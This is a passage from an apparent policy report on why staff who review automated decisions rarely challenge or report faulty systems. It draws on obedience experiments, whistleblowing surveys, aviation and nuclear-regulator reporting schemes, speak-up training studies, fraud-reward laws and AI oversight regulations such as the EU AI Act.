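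In 2026 Bernstein's team returned to the brain-bleed case and varied how the radiologist worked. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors found fault with a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist looked twice. The article also quotes a warning about biases "incentivizing radiologists not to disagree with AI". AJMC (2026), a medical news site, notes that nobody yet knows whether a second look also reduces blame when the AI misses the abnormality.

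A second look may not make patients safer. In the heart-sound trial, participants who decided first also assessed each recording twice, and they did no better overall than the others. The tasks are different, but double reading could protect a hospital's radiologists better in court without reducing the number of bleeds they miss.

These studies supply some of the evidence about blame that Albright's account of the Kentucky judges lacked, since it relied on anecdotes. But participants read a short text alone, without hearing expert witnesses or arguing with other jurors, and most real malpractice claims settle before trial. The studies also cover only cases where the patient has already been harmed. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor's overall risk depends on how likely that harm is. If she is confident that the AI is wrong, overruling it may still be safer for her, because a patient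 who recovers has no injury to sue over.

An officer who cancels a benefit debt is unlikely to face a jury. Her manager decides whether to blame her, and the manager may have chosen the software. None of these experiments measured how managers would judge an employee who overruled a system.

### Orders from a person in the room

The best-known experiments on obeying a superior date from the early 1960s. The psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give a man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. When volunteers hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on. In Milgram's standard version, 26 of 40 continued to the end.

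His variations are more relevant to an office than that total. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, about a fifth of the volunteers continued to the end. When two other participants, also actors, refused to go on, 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end. But when somebody else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with the test, 37 of 40 did. A caseworker is most like those 37 when approving a figure that a program has calculated and another department will collect.

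The full procedure is hard to repeat for ethical reasons, so Jerry Burger's *Replicating Milgram* (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the actor first demands to be let out. In the basic version, 70% of Burger's 40 participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. In Milgram's standard version, 79% of those who passed that point went to the end. At that rate, about 55% of Burger's participants would have finished (0.70 × 0.79), but nobody can know whether they would have.

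Burger also tried a version in which participants first watched someone else refuse. Of these participants, 63% were still ready to continue, so one dissenter made little difference. Milgram's two dissenters had a much larger effect, but they refused later, when the shocks were stronger.

Critics dispute what Milgram measured. The psychologist Gina Perry listened to the original recordings for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012) and found that the experimenter often departed from his script and pressed people harder than Milgram had reported. She and colleagues later analysed unpublished records of what the volunteers had believed, and found that those who were sure the shocks were real tended to stop earlier. Some of the obedience therefore came from people who suspected nobody was being hurt.

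The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher doubt that the volunteers were following orders. They think people continued because they believed in the study's scientific purpose. The experimenter's last and bluntest prompt was "You have no other choice, you must go on", and in Burger's study everyone who heard it refused. If Haslam and Reicher are right, an employer gets more compliance by persuading staff that the system serves a good cause than by threatening them. The banker's remark that a bank is there to make money fits their account better than Milgram's.

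It is hard to find a study, even from 2025 or 2026, that gives people a faulty AI system, a manager who wants the work finished and a way to report the fault. The obedience experiments did not use AI. In the AI experiments described here, participants had no boss and could reject advice on a case, but none of the experiments tested whether they would report the system to someone who could fix it.

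### How much these experiments explain

Failure to notice explains a large share of individual errors. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, participants accepted 42% of the wrong verdicts. But failure to notice does not explain well why a fault survives for years in a large organisation. If each doctor has a 12.5% chance of noticing that a program has got worse, as in the trial, and ten doctors use it independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 74% (1 − 0.875¹⁰). If each doctor's chance is 37.5%, the share who noticed when asked, it rises to about 99%. An agency with hundreds of officers will almost certainly have somebody who knows about the fault, as Centrelink did.

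Fear of blame can explain why a person who has noticed an error lets it stand. The gap of 23 percentage points in mock jurors' verdicts on two radiologists who missed the same bleed is large enough to affect how a careful professional works. But the jurors judged only doctors who accepted or overrode advice on one patient, so little can be inferred from their verdicts about escalation.

It is harder to estimate how much of the failure company interests and obedience explain. The interviews show that some professionals defer to their employer without any order or threat, but not how many. In Milgram's experiments, compliance with the same procedure ranged from 10% to over 90% depending on the set-up, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate for an office. They are evidence, though, against the idea that people stay silent mainly because of weak character.

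No participant in these experiments risked dismissal. The Swiss students earned an average bonus of about 6 francs, the recruiters and bankers earned roughly €4 to €6, and Burger's participants could keep their $50 if they walked out. No ethics board would let a researcher put someone's job at risk, so these experiments cannot measure how a mortgage or a pension affects the decision to speak up. They are also too short to make people feel that speaking up is futile, because participants go home the same day.

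## Surveys of why employees do not report problems

Unlike experiments, surveys can reach people who noticed something wrong at work and had a job to lose. Most of these surveys cover general misconduct, such as theft or bullying, rather than faulty software. Researchers can use them to compare fear of retaliation with the belief that reporting is futile as reasons for silence, and to see what happens to people who do report.

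The share of employees who stay silent about misconduct is uncertain. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US membership body that promotes corporate ethics programmes, surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries for *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023). Of those who had seen misconduct, 72% said they had reported it. Ethisphere, a compliance company, put the figure at half in its *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which drew on 1.2 million responses.

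The definition of reporting accounts for some of this variation. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals from US federal employees, surveyed about 42,000 of them in 2010. Eleven percent said they had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, "illegal or wasteful activities" involving their agency in the past year. MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) counts 65% of this group as having reported the activity, but the survey's list of people they might have told included friends and relatives. Only 33% had told their immediate supervisor, and 5% their agency's inspector general.

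### Fear and futility as stated reasons

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time MBA students. Thirty-four said they had at some point felt they "could not openly raise an issue of concern" to someone above them. Twelve feared being given a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging a relationship, ten thought speaking up was futile and nine feared retaliation. The sample is too small for the order of these reasons to mean much. Of the 34, 26 believed that colleagues knew of the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. One man at an electronics firm said he and his colleagues were all frustrated by a faulty system, but "nobody in Texas is responding".

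In larger surveys, futility is more often the main reason employees give for not reporting problems. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, MSPB's 1983 survey found that 69% of federal employees who knew of misconduct had not reported it. The most common reason, given by 53%, was that nothing would be done.

*Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) reports a survey of 7,663 officials at 118 agencies. Of these, 2,981 had direct knowledge of wrongdoing but did not report it, and had no official duty to do so. They could choose more than one reason for not reporting. The most common was "I didn't think anything would be done about it" (38%), while 24% feared reprisal from the wrongdoer, colleagues or the organisation. Of those who feared the wrongdoer, 82% described a case that involved a supervisor or a more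 senior manager.

The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* (2024) reports that 34% of surveyed employees who had not spoken up feared for their job, and the same share doubted that their employer would act. The survey covered more than 12,000 employees in 16 countries, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024).

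| Survey | Whose reasons | Futility | Fear of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* | 40 employees, about any concern | 25% | 22.5% |
| Brown, 2008 | 2,981 Australian officials who had kept quiet | 38% | 24% |
| MSPB, 2010 | About 42,000 federal employees, imagining a case | 54% | 37% (dismissal, demotion or suspension) |
| GAO, undated | About 160 people who had not raised concerns | 69% | 35% |
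| Institute of Business Ethics, 2024 | Employees who had not spoken up | 34% | 34% (losing their job) |

The design of the questions may exaggerate how far futility leads fear of reprisal as a reason for not reporting. MSPB listed about ten personal consequences as separate items, including a poor appraisal, a lost promotion and a reputation for disloyalty. Someone who worried about only one of these would not appear in the 37%. In Brown's survey, the figure for the most common single fear was 19%, and it rose to 24% when the researchers combined the three sources of reprisal.

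MSPB concluded that employees care more about whether the agency will act than about unpleasant consequences for themselves. It based this partly on a second question, about what would encourage staff to report problems. In MSPB's chart, 90% considered action to correct the problem important, and only 62% considered protection from reprisal important. But the detailed answers about protection add up to just 77%, whereas those for the other items add up to about 100%. The 2.5% listed as calling protection "somewhat important" is probably a misprint for 25.5%, which would raise the 62% to 85%. Slightly more people rated protection "very important" (59%) than action (57%). So the survey supports ranking futility ahead of fear of reprisal on one question, but the two are close to tied on the other.

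The reasons employees give may also be excuses. Some frightened people may prefer to answer "nothing would be done", which blames the employer, rather than admit they were afraid. Brown's book raises the same doubt about the 21% of silent officials who said they lacked evidence.

Managers may overrate the importance of legal protection. In the Australian survey, officials who had reported outside their formal duties rated ten possible reasons for doing so on a scale from 1 to 4. Legal protection came last, at 2.4, but managers had guessed 3.1. These officials had all spoken up, so their ratings can't show what would have persuaded those who did not.

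### Feared and actual retaliation

MSPB asked employees what had happened after others identified them as the source of a report. In 2010, 44% said nothing had happened to them, 13% said they had been threatened and 22% said they had suffered a reprisal. More than half of those who reported had never been identified. If none of them suffered a reprisal, about 9% of everyone who reported did (0.425 × 0.216 ≈ 0.092). This is between the 2% and 20% used earlier for the benefits officer, although the risk may be higher for people who told a manager rather than a friend.

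Other surveys report much higher rates. *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) covers 17,778 people at 46 organisations in Australia and New Zealand. Of those who had reported wrongdoing, 42% felt that managers or colleagues had treated them badly. Managers and compliance staff thought the same in 34% of the cases they knew about, which suggests that the bad treatment was not just the reporters' impression. Third Sector's *An overwhelming 81 per cent of whistleblowers face negative repercussions* gives the same project's figure for "negative repercussions" of any kind as 81.6%.

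ECI's figures for the United States are even less stable. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018) found that 44% of those who reported misconduct experienced retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022), a brief from a Native American tribe's ethics office, cites ECI's 2020 figure as 79%. Retaliation is unlikely to have increased that much in seven years. ECI changed its retaliation questions for the 2020 edition and warns that its global figures from then on can't be compared with earlier ones. Its latest global figure is 46%, which counts anyone who experienced retaliation after at least one report.

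These rates do not show whether staff are right to be afraid. In Transparency International New Zealand's *Ethics at Work in Aotearoa*, which gives the country's results from the Institute of Business Ethics survey, 34% thought speaking up might jeopardise their job, and 42% of those who had spoken up reported retaliation. The two figures cannot be compared to find out whether the fear is justified, because the 34% is the share of people who mentioned a fear, not their estimate of the risk. Morrison and Milliken suspected that office gossip makes staff too pessimistic. To test this, a survey would have to ask silent employees how likely they thought retaliation was, then compare their answers with what happened to colleagues in similar cases.

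The cases would need to be similar because people may report mainly when it is fairly safe. Among the Australian officials in 2008 who were not themselves the target of the wrongdoing, 49% of those who reported it described a case involving someone senior to them, compared with 59% of those who kept quiet. The silent group might therefore have suffered more retaliation than the reporters did if they had spoken up.

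Staff surveys also miss people who have lost their jobs. Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem, and their employers dismiss 100 of them and punish another 200 in milder ways. The true retaliation rate is 30%, but a survey of the 900 who remain would put it at 22% (200 ÷ 900). In 2010, MSPB found that 9% of the roughly 400 employees who described reprisals or threats said they had been fired. It called this "odd", because they could have been in the sample only if the government had reinstated or rehired them. Brown's 2019 survey partly avoids the problem because it also covered previous employers, where about a quarter of those who reported a concern had done so.

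Griffith University's *Most deserving whistleblowers get no protection new research shows* (2021) describes an analysis of more than 1,300 cases at 33 organisations, most of them public. More than half of the whistleblowers who experienced serious repercussions received no remedy.

### How often a report achieves something

Surveys can also test the belief that reporting is futile. In Brown's 2019 data, 37% of ordinary employees who had reported wrongdoing said their organisation found it and at least partly dealt with it. About 34% said that, as far as they knew, nobody had investigated, and another 18% did not know whether anyone had investigated or what the result was. Managers and compliance staff said wrongdoing was found and at least partly dealt with in 56% of the cases they knew about.

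Part of that gap could exist because organisations act on reports without telling the people who made them. An officer who gets no answer will probably assume that nothing happened, and so will the colleagues she tells. Silence from managers can therefore lead employees to believe that reporting is futile even where it works fairly well.

The chance of success here is far higher than the 5% in the earlier example of the benefits officer. But most of the organisations surveyed were already interested in handling reports well, and Brown doubts they were representative. Disciplining a thief is also simpler than getting a supplier to rewrite a program.

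### Do insecure staff report less?

Someone on a temporary contract has an obvious reason to keep quiet, since an employer can decline to renew it. The 2008 Australian survey offers some evidence that such staff report less often. Non-permanent staff made up 9.2% of the roughly 3,100 officials who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, but only 6.6% of the roughly 1,700 who reported it outside their formal duties. These figures mean that about 28% of the non-permanent staff in the two groups reported wrongdoing, compared with 36% of the permanent staff.

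The eight-point gap is modest, and job insecurity may not be the cause. Non-permanent staff are likely to be younger, newer and more junior, and the Australian comparison does not adjust for these differences. They may have been less sure of the rules or of whom to tell. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, 13 of the 40 interviewees mentioned their own inexperience, short service or low rank as a reason for silence. The Australian comparison also groups all non-permanent staff together, so it can't show how outsourced workers or people whose visas depend on their employer behave.

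Other evidence suggests that power matters independently of contract type. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of health-care workers, that link silence to feeling powerless. Permanent employees can feel powerless too, and Brown's 2008 survey found no difference in reporting between union members and non-members.

Senior people also keep quiet. In the consultancy EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members said they had chosen not to report a concern about misconduct in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Board members probably hear about more misconduct, so they have more chances to stay silent, but job security and high rank evidently don't guarantee that people will speak up. Senior lawyers and managers also stayed silent in the Robodebt case.

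### Faulty software in surveys about misconduct

An employee who suspects that a program is wrong may not think of it as misconduct. When MSPB asked federal employees to imagine seeing wrongdoing, their most common concern was whether they had enough proof, which 74% said would affect their decision. The next most common concerns, at 58% each, were whether the matter was serious enough and whether it counted as wrongdoing. All three were more common than concerns about futility or dismissal. The benefits officer would have reason to share all three.

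The retaliation rates mostly come from cases unlike a report of a software fault. In Brown's 2019 survey, 61% of reporters had raised a concern that involved bullying or victimisation. In the 2008 survey, only 1% of officials who reported outside their duties named a failure to correct serious mistakes as the worst wrongdoing they had seen. Reporting a software fault could be safer than accusing a colleague of bullying, because the reporter may not have to accuse anyone, but it could be more dangerous if the reporter's boss chose the software or has promised savings from it.

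LRN's *2026 Code of Conduct Report* (2026) found that only 9% of the corporate codes it analysed explicitly address AI or technology ethics, and that 66% of employees felt confident that they could report misconduct without retaliation. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) found that a third of more than 1,000 Americans feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject, as the compliance company LRN sells ethics training and the law firm Outten & Golden represents whistleblowers. According to Fair Play Talks, only 22% of Outten & Golden's respondents had witnessed misconduct, so most were predicting how they would behave.

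The National Nurses United survey mentioned earlier did cover algorithms that conflict with staff judgment, though the union campaigns on the issue. Roughly 80 respondents had made choices they disagreed with because of an algorithm they were not allowed to override. They could challenge it only by telling someone with more power that it was wrong.

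## Evidence on measures meant to make speaking up safer or more useful

In the formula for speaking up, an employer can reduce an employee's expected loss (qL) or raise the chance that someone acts on her warning (p). Regulators, factories, hospitals and lawmakers have tried both, mostly for problems unrelated to software. Some of their results apply better than others to staff who check automated decisions.

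### Aviation reports that the regulator cannot use

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had been discussing how low their clearance allowed them to fly. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, reports that United Airlines said its own crews had found such clearances confusing and that it had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* instead records that United shared its incident only within the company.

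The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the body that punishes pilots could not also receive reports of their own mistakes. NASA took over in April 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, a NASA researcher. An FAA official had also insisted on strong immunity for people who reported, so the change of recipient may not explain the whole increase.

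A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with her name on a detachable strip. Two analysts read it within five working days and may phone her with questions. They then return the strip as proof that she reported, and destroy the original. The FAA may not use the report to punish her unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of her mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

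- She broke the rule by accident.
- The incident involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had found no other violation by her in the previous five years.
- She reported within ten days.

Immunity makes reporting safer and also makes silence riskier (sD in the formula), because a pilot who keeps quiet can have her licence suspended if the FAA finds out, while one who reports keeps it. People also report for other reasons, since AOPA says that about 42% of reports involve no broken rule. NASA had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023.

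When a report describes a hazard, NASA can't fix it, so it sends an anonymous alert to an organisation that can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. In the system's first quarter of operation, NASA sent 130 alerts, received 108 responses and learned that somebody was acting on 70 of them. Responses later became less common. NASA (2016) counted 939 responses to the 2,212 alerts it sent between 2006 and 2015, or 42%.

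The 1,464 reports led to 70 actions, or about one for every 21 reports. That is close to the 5% chance of being heeded that kept the benefits officer silent. The comparison is rough, because many reports describe a personal slip that needs no repair, and several can concern the same hazard. Still, it suggests that people will report even when action is fairly unlikely, if reporting is safe and takes little effort.

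Although ASRS offered independence and confidentiality, air traffic controllers supplied only about 1% of its reports until late 2009, when it began receiving copies from a separate programme for controllers. Their share then rose to about 10%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that voluntary reporting works only if people believe it will bring a meaningful response. These counts cannot show whether flying became safer, and SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against basing statistics on the number of reports alone.

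The benefits officer needs a different kind of protection, because she fears her employer's reaction when she points out somebody else's mistake, while the FAA promises not to punish a pilot for her own. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* describes a model closer to the officer's situation, in which pilots report to their own airline under an agreement between the airline, the union and the FAA. Immunity could still help the officer by preventing her own memo from being used against her over the wrong debts she had already approved, provided she reported promptly.

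An outside body could also combine reports from officers in different offices. Twenty reports about late end dates from twenty offices would be hard to dismiss as one person's misunderstanding. But hiding a reporter's name would not protect her if only three people handled that kind of file.

### A cord that summons help

On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a defect pulls a cord, which lights up a signal board. A team leader comes over, and the line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the work station. The worker needs no proof or permission and gets an answer within moments. The cord therefore makes it easier to speak up and more likely that someone will act on the warning.

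A car plant in Fremont, California, offers a rough before-and-after comparison. Former workers told the radio programme This American Life in 2010 that under General Motors, anyone who stopped the line could expect to be fired. So they let cars with obvious defects go past, and other workers repaired them later. General Motors closed the plant in 1982. It reopened two years later as a joint venture with Toyota, which brought in the cord for stopping the line and rehired much of the old workforce. The quality of the cars improved greatly.

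Results improved over two years without the workers becoming braver. But Toyota changed their training, managers and job security as well as introducing the cord, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the cord.

An agency could easily give its officers a button that puts a doubtful debt on hold, but ensuring that someone responds when they press it is harder. A stopped assembly line costs the factory money every minute, whereas a debt on hold can sit in a queue for months and bother only the claimant. Managers can also punish officers for using the button without threatening anyone. An officer with a quota of 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, so a hold that takes 16 minutes of paperwork puts her two files behind.

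### Formal dissent at a nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear plants, has formal procedures for employees who think it is wrong. The NRC staff poster *Raising a Differing View in an Innovative Environment* lists two, alongside informal talks and an open-door policy. Someone who helps write or review a document can formally decline to agree with it, which the agency calls non-concurrence. An employee or contractor can also file a "differing professional opinion" against an established technical, legal or policy position, which the NRC then formally evaluates.

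A procedure that gives staff the right to have an objection evaluated should make the objection more likely to be heeded, because a manager can't simply leave it unanswered. Colleen Taylor had nothing like it when she wrote to the head of her department about Robodebt. However, the procedure does little to make speaking up safer, since colleagues will often know who objected.

In a survey of NRC staff who had objected formally, three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). Sixty-three percent felt excluded from work activities, and 25% thought the agency had passed them over for promotion. Only 32% said it had fully considered their views before deciding. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer the survey, and a poor review can have other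 causes, but the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about reviews.

With these figures, the benefits officer would still stay silent. Even if full consideration always led to a repair, raising her chance of being heeded from 5% to 32%, her expected gain would be €6,400 (0.32 × €20,000). If a poor review cost her €10,000 in lost raises (an invented figure), a 75% chance of one would mean an expected loss of €7,500.

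Many NRC employees seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The same group's *Chillin’ at the NRC* reports that nearly a fifth of the workforce expected a differing professional opinion to have negative repercussions. The group often criticizes the NRC, but the survey results it quotes are about the agency's own staff.

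In January 2018, a 100-page study of reprisals circulated inside the NRC. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, points out that the study's author, Renee Pedersen, had managed both dissent procedures for years. The NRC replied that the study "was not a consensus product" and did not represent its final analysis. But the agency has listed the study among the feedback that a revised directive on differing professional opinions was meant to address.

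The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) wants the NRC to hear differing views "without consuming disproportionate resources" and to scale its response to how much each view matters for safety. This is sensible, but an agency applying this approach to automated decisions would have to judge the underlying fault rather than the single case. One wrong debt of €2,400 looks too small for a formal inquiry, even if the same fault produces 4,000 such debts a year.

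The NRC's experience is more relevant to humans in the loop than the aviation scheme is, because the NRC's dissenters are also office staff who dispute their own institution's position. It suggests that a formal right to object can exist for years while most of the people it is meant for avoid using it.

### Training nurses and doctors to speak up

Hospitals often respond to staff silence with courses that teach phrases for challenging a colleague and have staff rehearse them in role play. *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of a 50-minute workshop for 71 practising anaesthesiologists in Boston. Thirty-five took the workshop before a simulated operation and 36 took it afterwards. During the simulation, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthesiologist each did something that called for a challenge.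 Videos showed no significant difference between the groups in how often they spoke up in any of the three events. The obstacles the doctors mentioned most often included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected.

Other trials had better results. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a review of 11 studies of assertiveness training for nurses. The training significantly improved the nurses' behaviour, but not their attitudes or confidence. *Interventions promoting employee “speaking-up” within healthcare workplaces* (Jones, Blake and colleagues, 2021) includes several studies that found almost the reverse. After a course in South Korea, for example, medical students felt more confident about raising a colleague's error but not a senior doctor's. Another course improved junior doctors' attitudes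 but not their behaviour, although the researchers tested them on breaking bad news to patients, which is a poor measure of whether they would challenge a superior.

Much of the measured "behaviour" also took place in simulations, where a nurse who challenges an actor playing a surgeon doesn't have to work with him the next day. Jones and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found that the vast majority measured either perceptions or speaking up in a classroom or simulator. *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses* (Lee, De Gagne and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies. All of them measured learning, two measured the effect on nurses' behaviour, and none measured outcomes for patients.

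O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, also found mixed results across 14 programmes and doubted that education alone is enough. The formula would predict this, because a course can correct an employee's belief that she needs solid proof before speaking up, but it does not change how her manager will react or whether anyone will repair the fault.

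The success of programmes that involve managers depends heavily on what the managers do. One study reviewed by Jones and colleagues introduced a staff forum at 25 medical practices. It failed at seven, and at each of these a physician or practice manager kept control of the agenda or suppressed criticism. Some hospitals sent executives round the wards to ask about safety problems. In one programme, hospital leaders resolved 96% of the issues that staff raised, and over six years the share of participants who said they now reported more incidents rose from 30% to 90.5%. Where executives promised to respond and then did not, staff became less willing to take part in later efforts. Inviting warnings about software and then ignoring them may therefore leave an agency worse off than not inviting them at all.

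One project that tracked deaths tried to improve the culture at ten US hospitals and succeeded at six. Death rates fell further at those six than at the other four, but this may be because better-run hospitals were more able to improve both their culture and their death rates.

Nurses and doctors in these courses practise interrupting someone in an urgent situation. The benefits officer usually has time to think and can write an email, so finding the words is less of a problem for her. Taylor found them without a course, and her managers might have been better candidates for training. *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message*, a study of simulated patient discharges, recommends teaching people how to receive a warning as well as how to give one.

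### Paying people who expose fraud

Rewards are meant to outweigh the risks of speaking up, not remove them. The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, in which Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles on each case to find out who had first exposed it. Employees were first in 27 cases, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator.

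Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under duress or had seen their duties change significantly. The paper gives both 37% and 45% as the share who hid their identity. The lower figure fits the rest of the data, since it would mean that ten employees hid their identity and 17 did not, and 82% of 17 is 14 people. These are allegations by a small group, and some of the employees may have exposed the fraud in revenge for losing their jobs. But people who expected even worse treatment probably never came forward, so the sample may understate the usual consequences of speaking up.

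The US False Claims Act gives a person who exposes fraud against the government 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Three such cases in Dyck and colleagues' sample had already paid out $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after delays of five to ten years. Health-care companies receive a lot of government money, so their employees have a better chance of such a reward. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues allowed for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. However, the study compares one industry with all the others, and health-care staff may differ in ways nobody measured.

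The study found no sign that job protection had a similar effect. After a 2002 law strengthened protection for employees of listed companies, the share of frauds that employees exposed fell from 18% to 13%. But auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% in the same period, which would reduce everyone else's share even if employees came forward just as often. The study also covered only about two years after the law.

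Critics object that large rewards encourage people to make weak claims. Dyck and colleagues tested this by counting lawsuits that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million, and found proportionally fewer of them in health care. This answers only part of the objection, because the lawsuits were shareholder class actions, not claims by employees. Rewards could still overwhelm investigators with poor tips that never lead to such a lawsuit.

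Heemin Lee of Baruch College later studied state laws that let whistleblowers keep part of the recovered money and concluded that they can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*. Another worry is that rewards will lead employees to skip their managers and go straight to the authorities. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, reviewed False Claims Act cases filed from 2007 to 2010 and found that the overwhelming majority of employees had first reported internally. These employees all later sued, so their employers had presumably not satisfied them.

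A reward could easily change the benefits officer's decision. At a 5% chance of success, she would need about €220,000 to close the €11,000 gap between her expected loss and her expected gain, and 15% of one year's wrong debts would be €1.44 million. But a share of recovered money makes sense only when the government is the victim and gets money back. Here the agency has taken €9.6 million from claimants, so a successful warning would oblige it to refund them, and any reward would have to come out of those refunds or the agency's own budget. The American model would fit better if a supplier had knowingly sold the agency faulty software.

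## What oversight and whistleblower laws give the person who objects

Few people who check automated decisions could claim a reward for exposing fraud. Most depend on laws about human oversight of software and on general whistleblower laws. To help the benefits officer, a law would have to give her the time and training to recognise a wrong output, let her refuse it, protect her when she does, and give her somewhere to report a fault in the whole program.

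### When a human reviewer exempts the organisation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation that relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention.

The right belongs to the claimant, not the officer. The word "solely" also gives an agency a reason to involve an officer, because Article 22 stops applying once she plays a real part in the decision. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, token involvement therefore doesn't count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score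 can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender makes the final decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction on automated decisions but still distinguishes solely automated decisions from others, defining them as those with "no meaningful human involvement". In its guidance on AI, the ICO expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation against other information and to have the authority to reject it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its outputs, the ICO may treat the decisions as automated.

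California's new privacy regulations take effect on 1 January 2027 and work in much the same way. *Navigating the California and Colorado ADMT rules* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their test of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A company whose reviewers meet all three conditions falls outside the rules on automated decisions.

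All these laws cover whether a reviewer can reject an automated decision, but not what happens to her afterwards. Polish job-centre counsellors had the authority to change a profile, but they changed about one in 170. If a reviewer's involvement is found to be only a formality, her employer loses an exemption, but she gets no extra time, training or protection.

### What the EU AI Act requires of employers

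The EU's AI Act places direct duties on the makers and users of high-risk AI systems, which include those that help decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 14, the maker must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need.

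Article 26 also requires an organisation to suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This is close to what the benefits officer wants, but the duty falls on her agency, so she still has to persuade a manager that the fault is serious. That manager may be the one who promised savings from the program.

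The EDPS wrote in its 2025 paper that operators can exercise real control only if they do not fear "implicit or explicit consequences" for overriding the system. It also recommended stable contracts, fair wages and enough time for each review. The paper does not interpret the law, and Article 26 does not expressly include any of these conditions. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes time, but an agency that trains its staff and then gives them 60 files a day can argue that it has complied.

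The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act may not cover the officer's program, because it excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. That would probably exclude Robodebt's averaging and the Dutch municipality's Avola program. This is a large gap, because fixed rules can produce thousands of false debts.

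### Colorado's presumption that the score mattered

The EDPS also recommended that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the decisions are automated. Colorado has written a similar presumption into rules for its new law on automated decisions. The law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits, among other things. Its definition extends beyond AI, so it could include a program like Robodebt's. However, the law regulates "a person doing business in Colorado", which describes an insurer better than a state benefits office.

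The state's attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the central rule, which presumes that a system's score, ranking or classification of a person influenced the outcome if the employer reviewed it before or during the decision. In one of the rules' examples, the presumption applies to a hiring manager who interviews every candidate and reads their work samples, because she also looks at an AI score.

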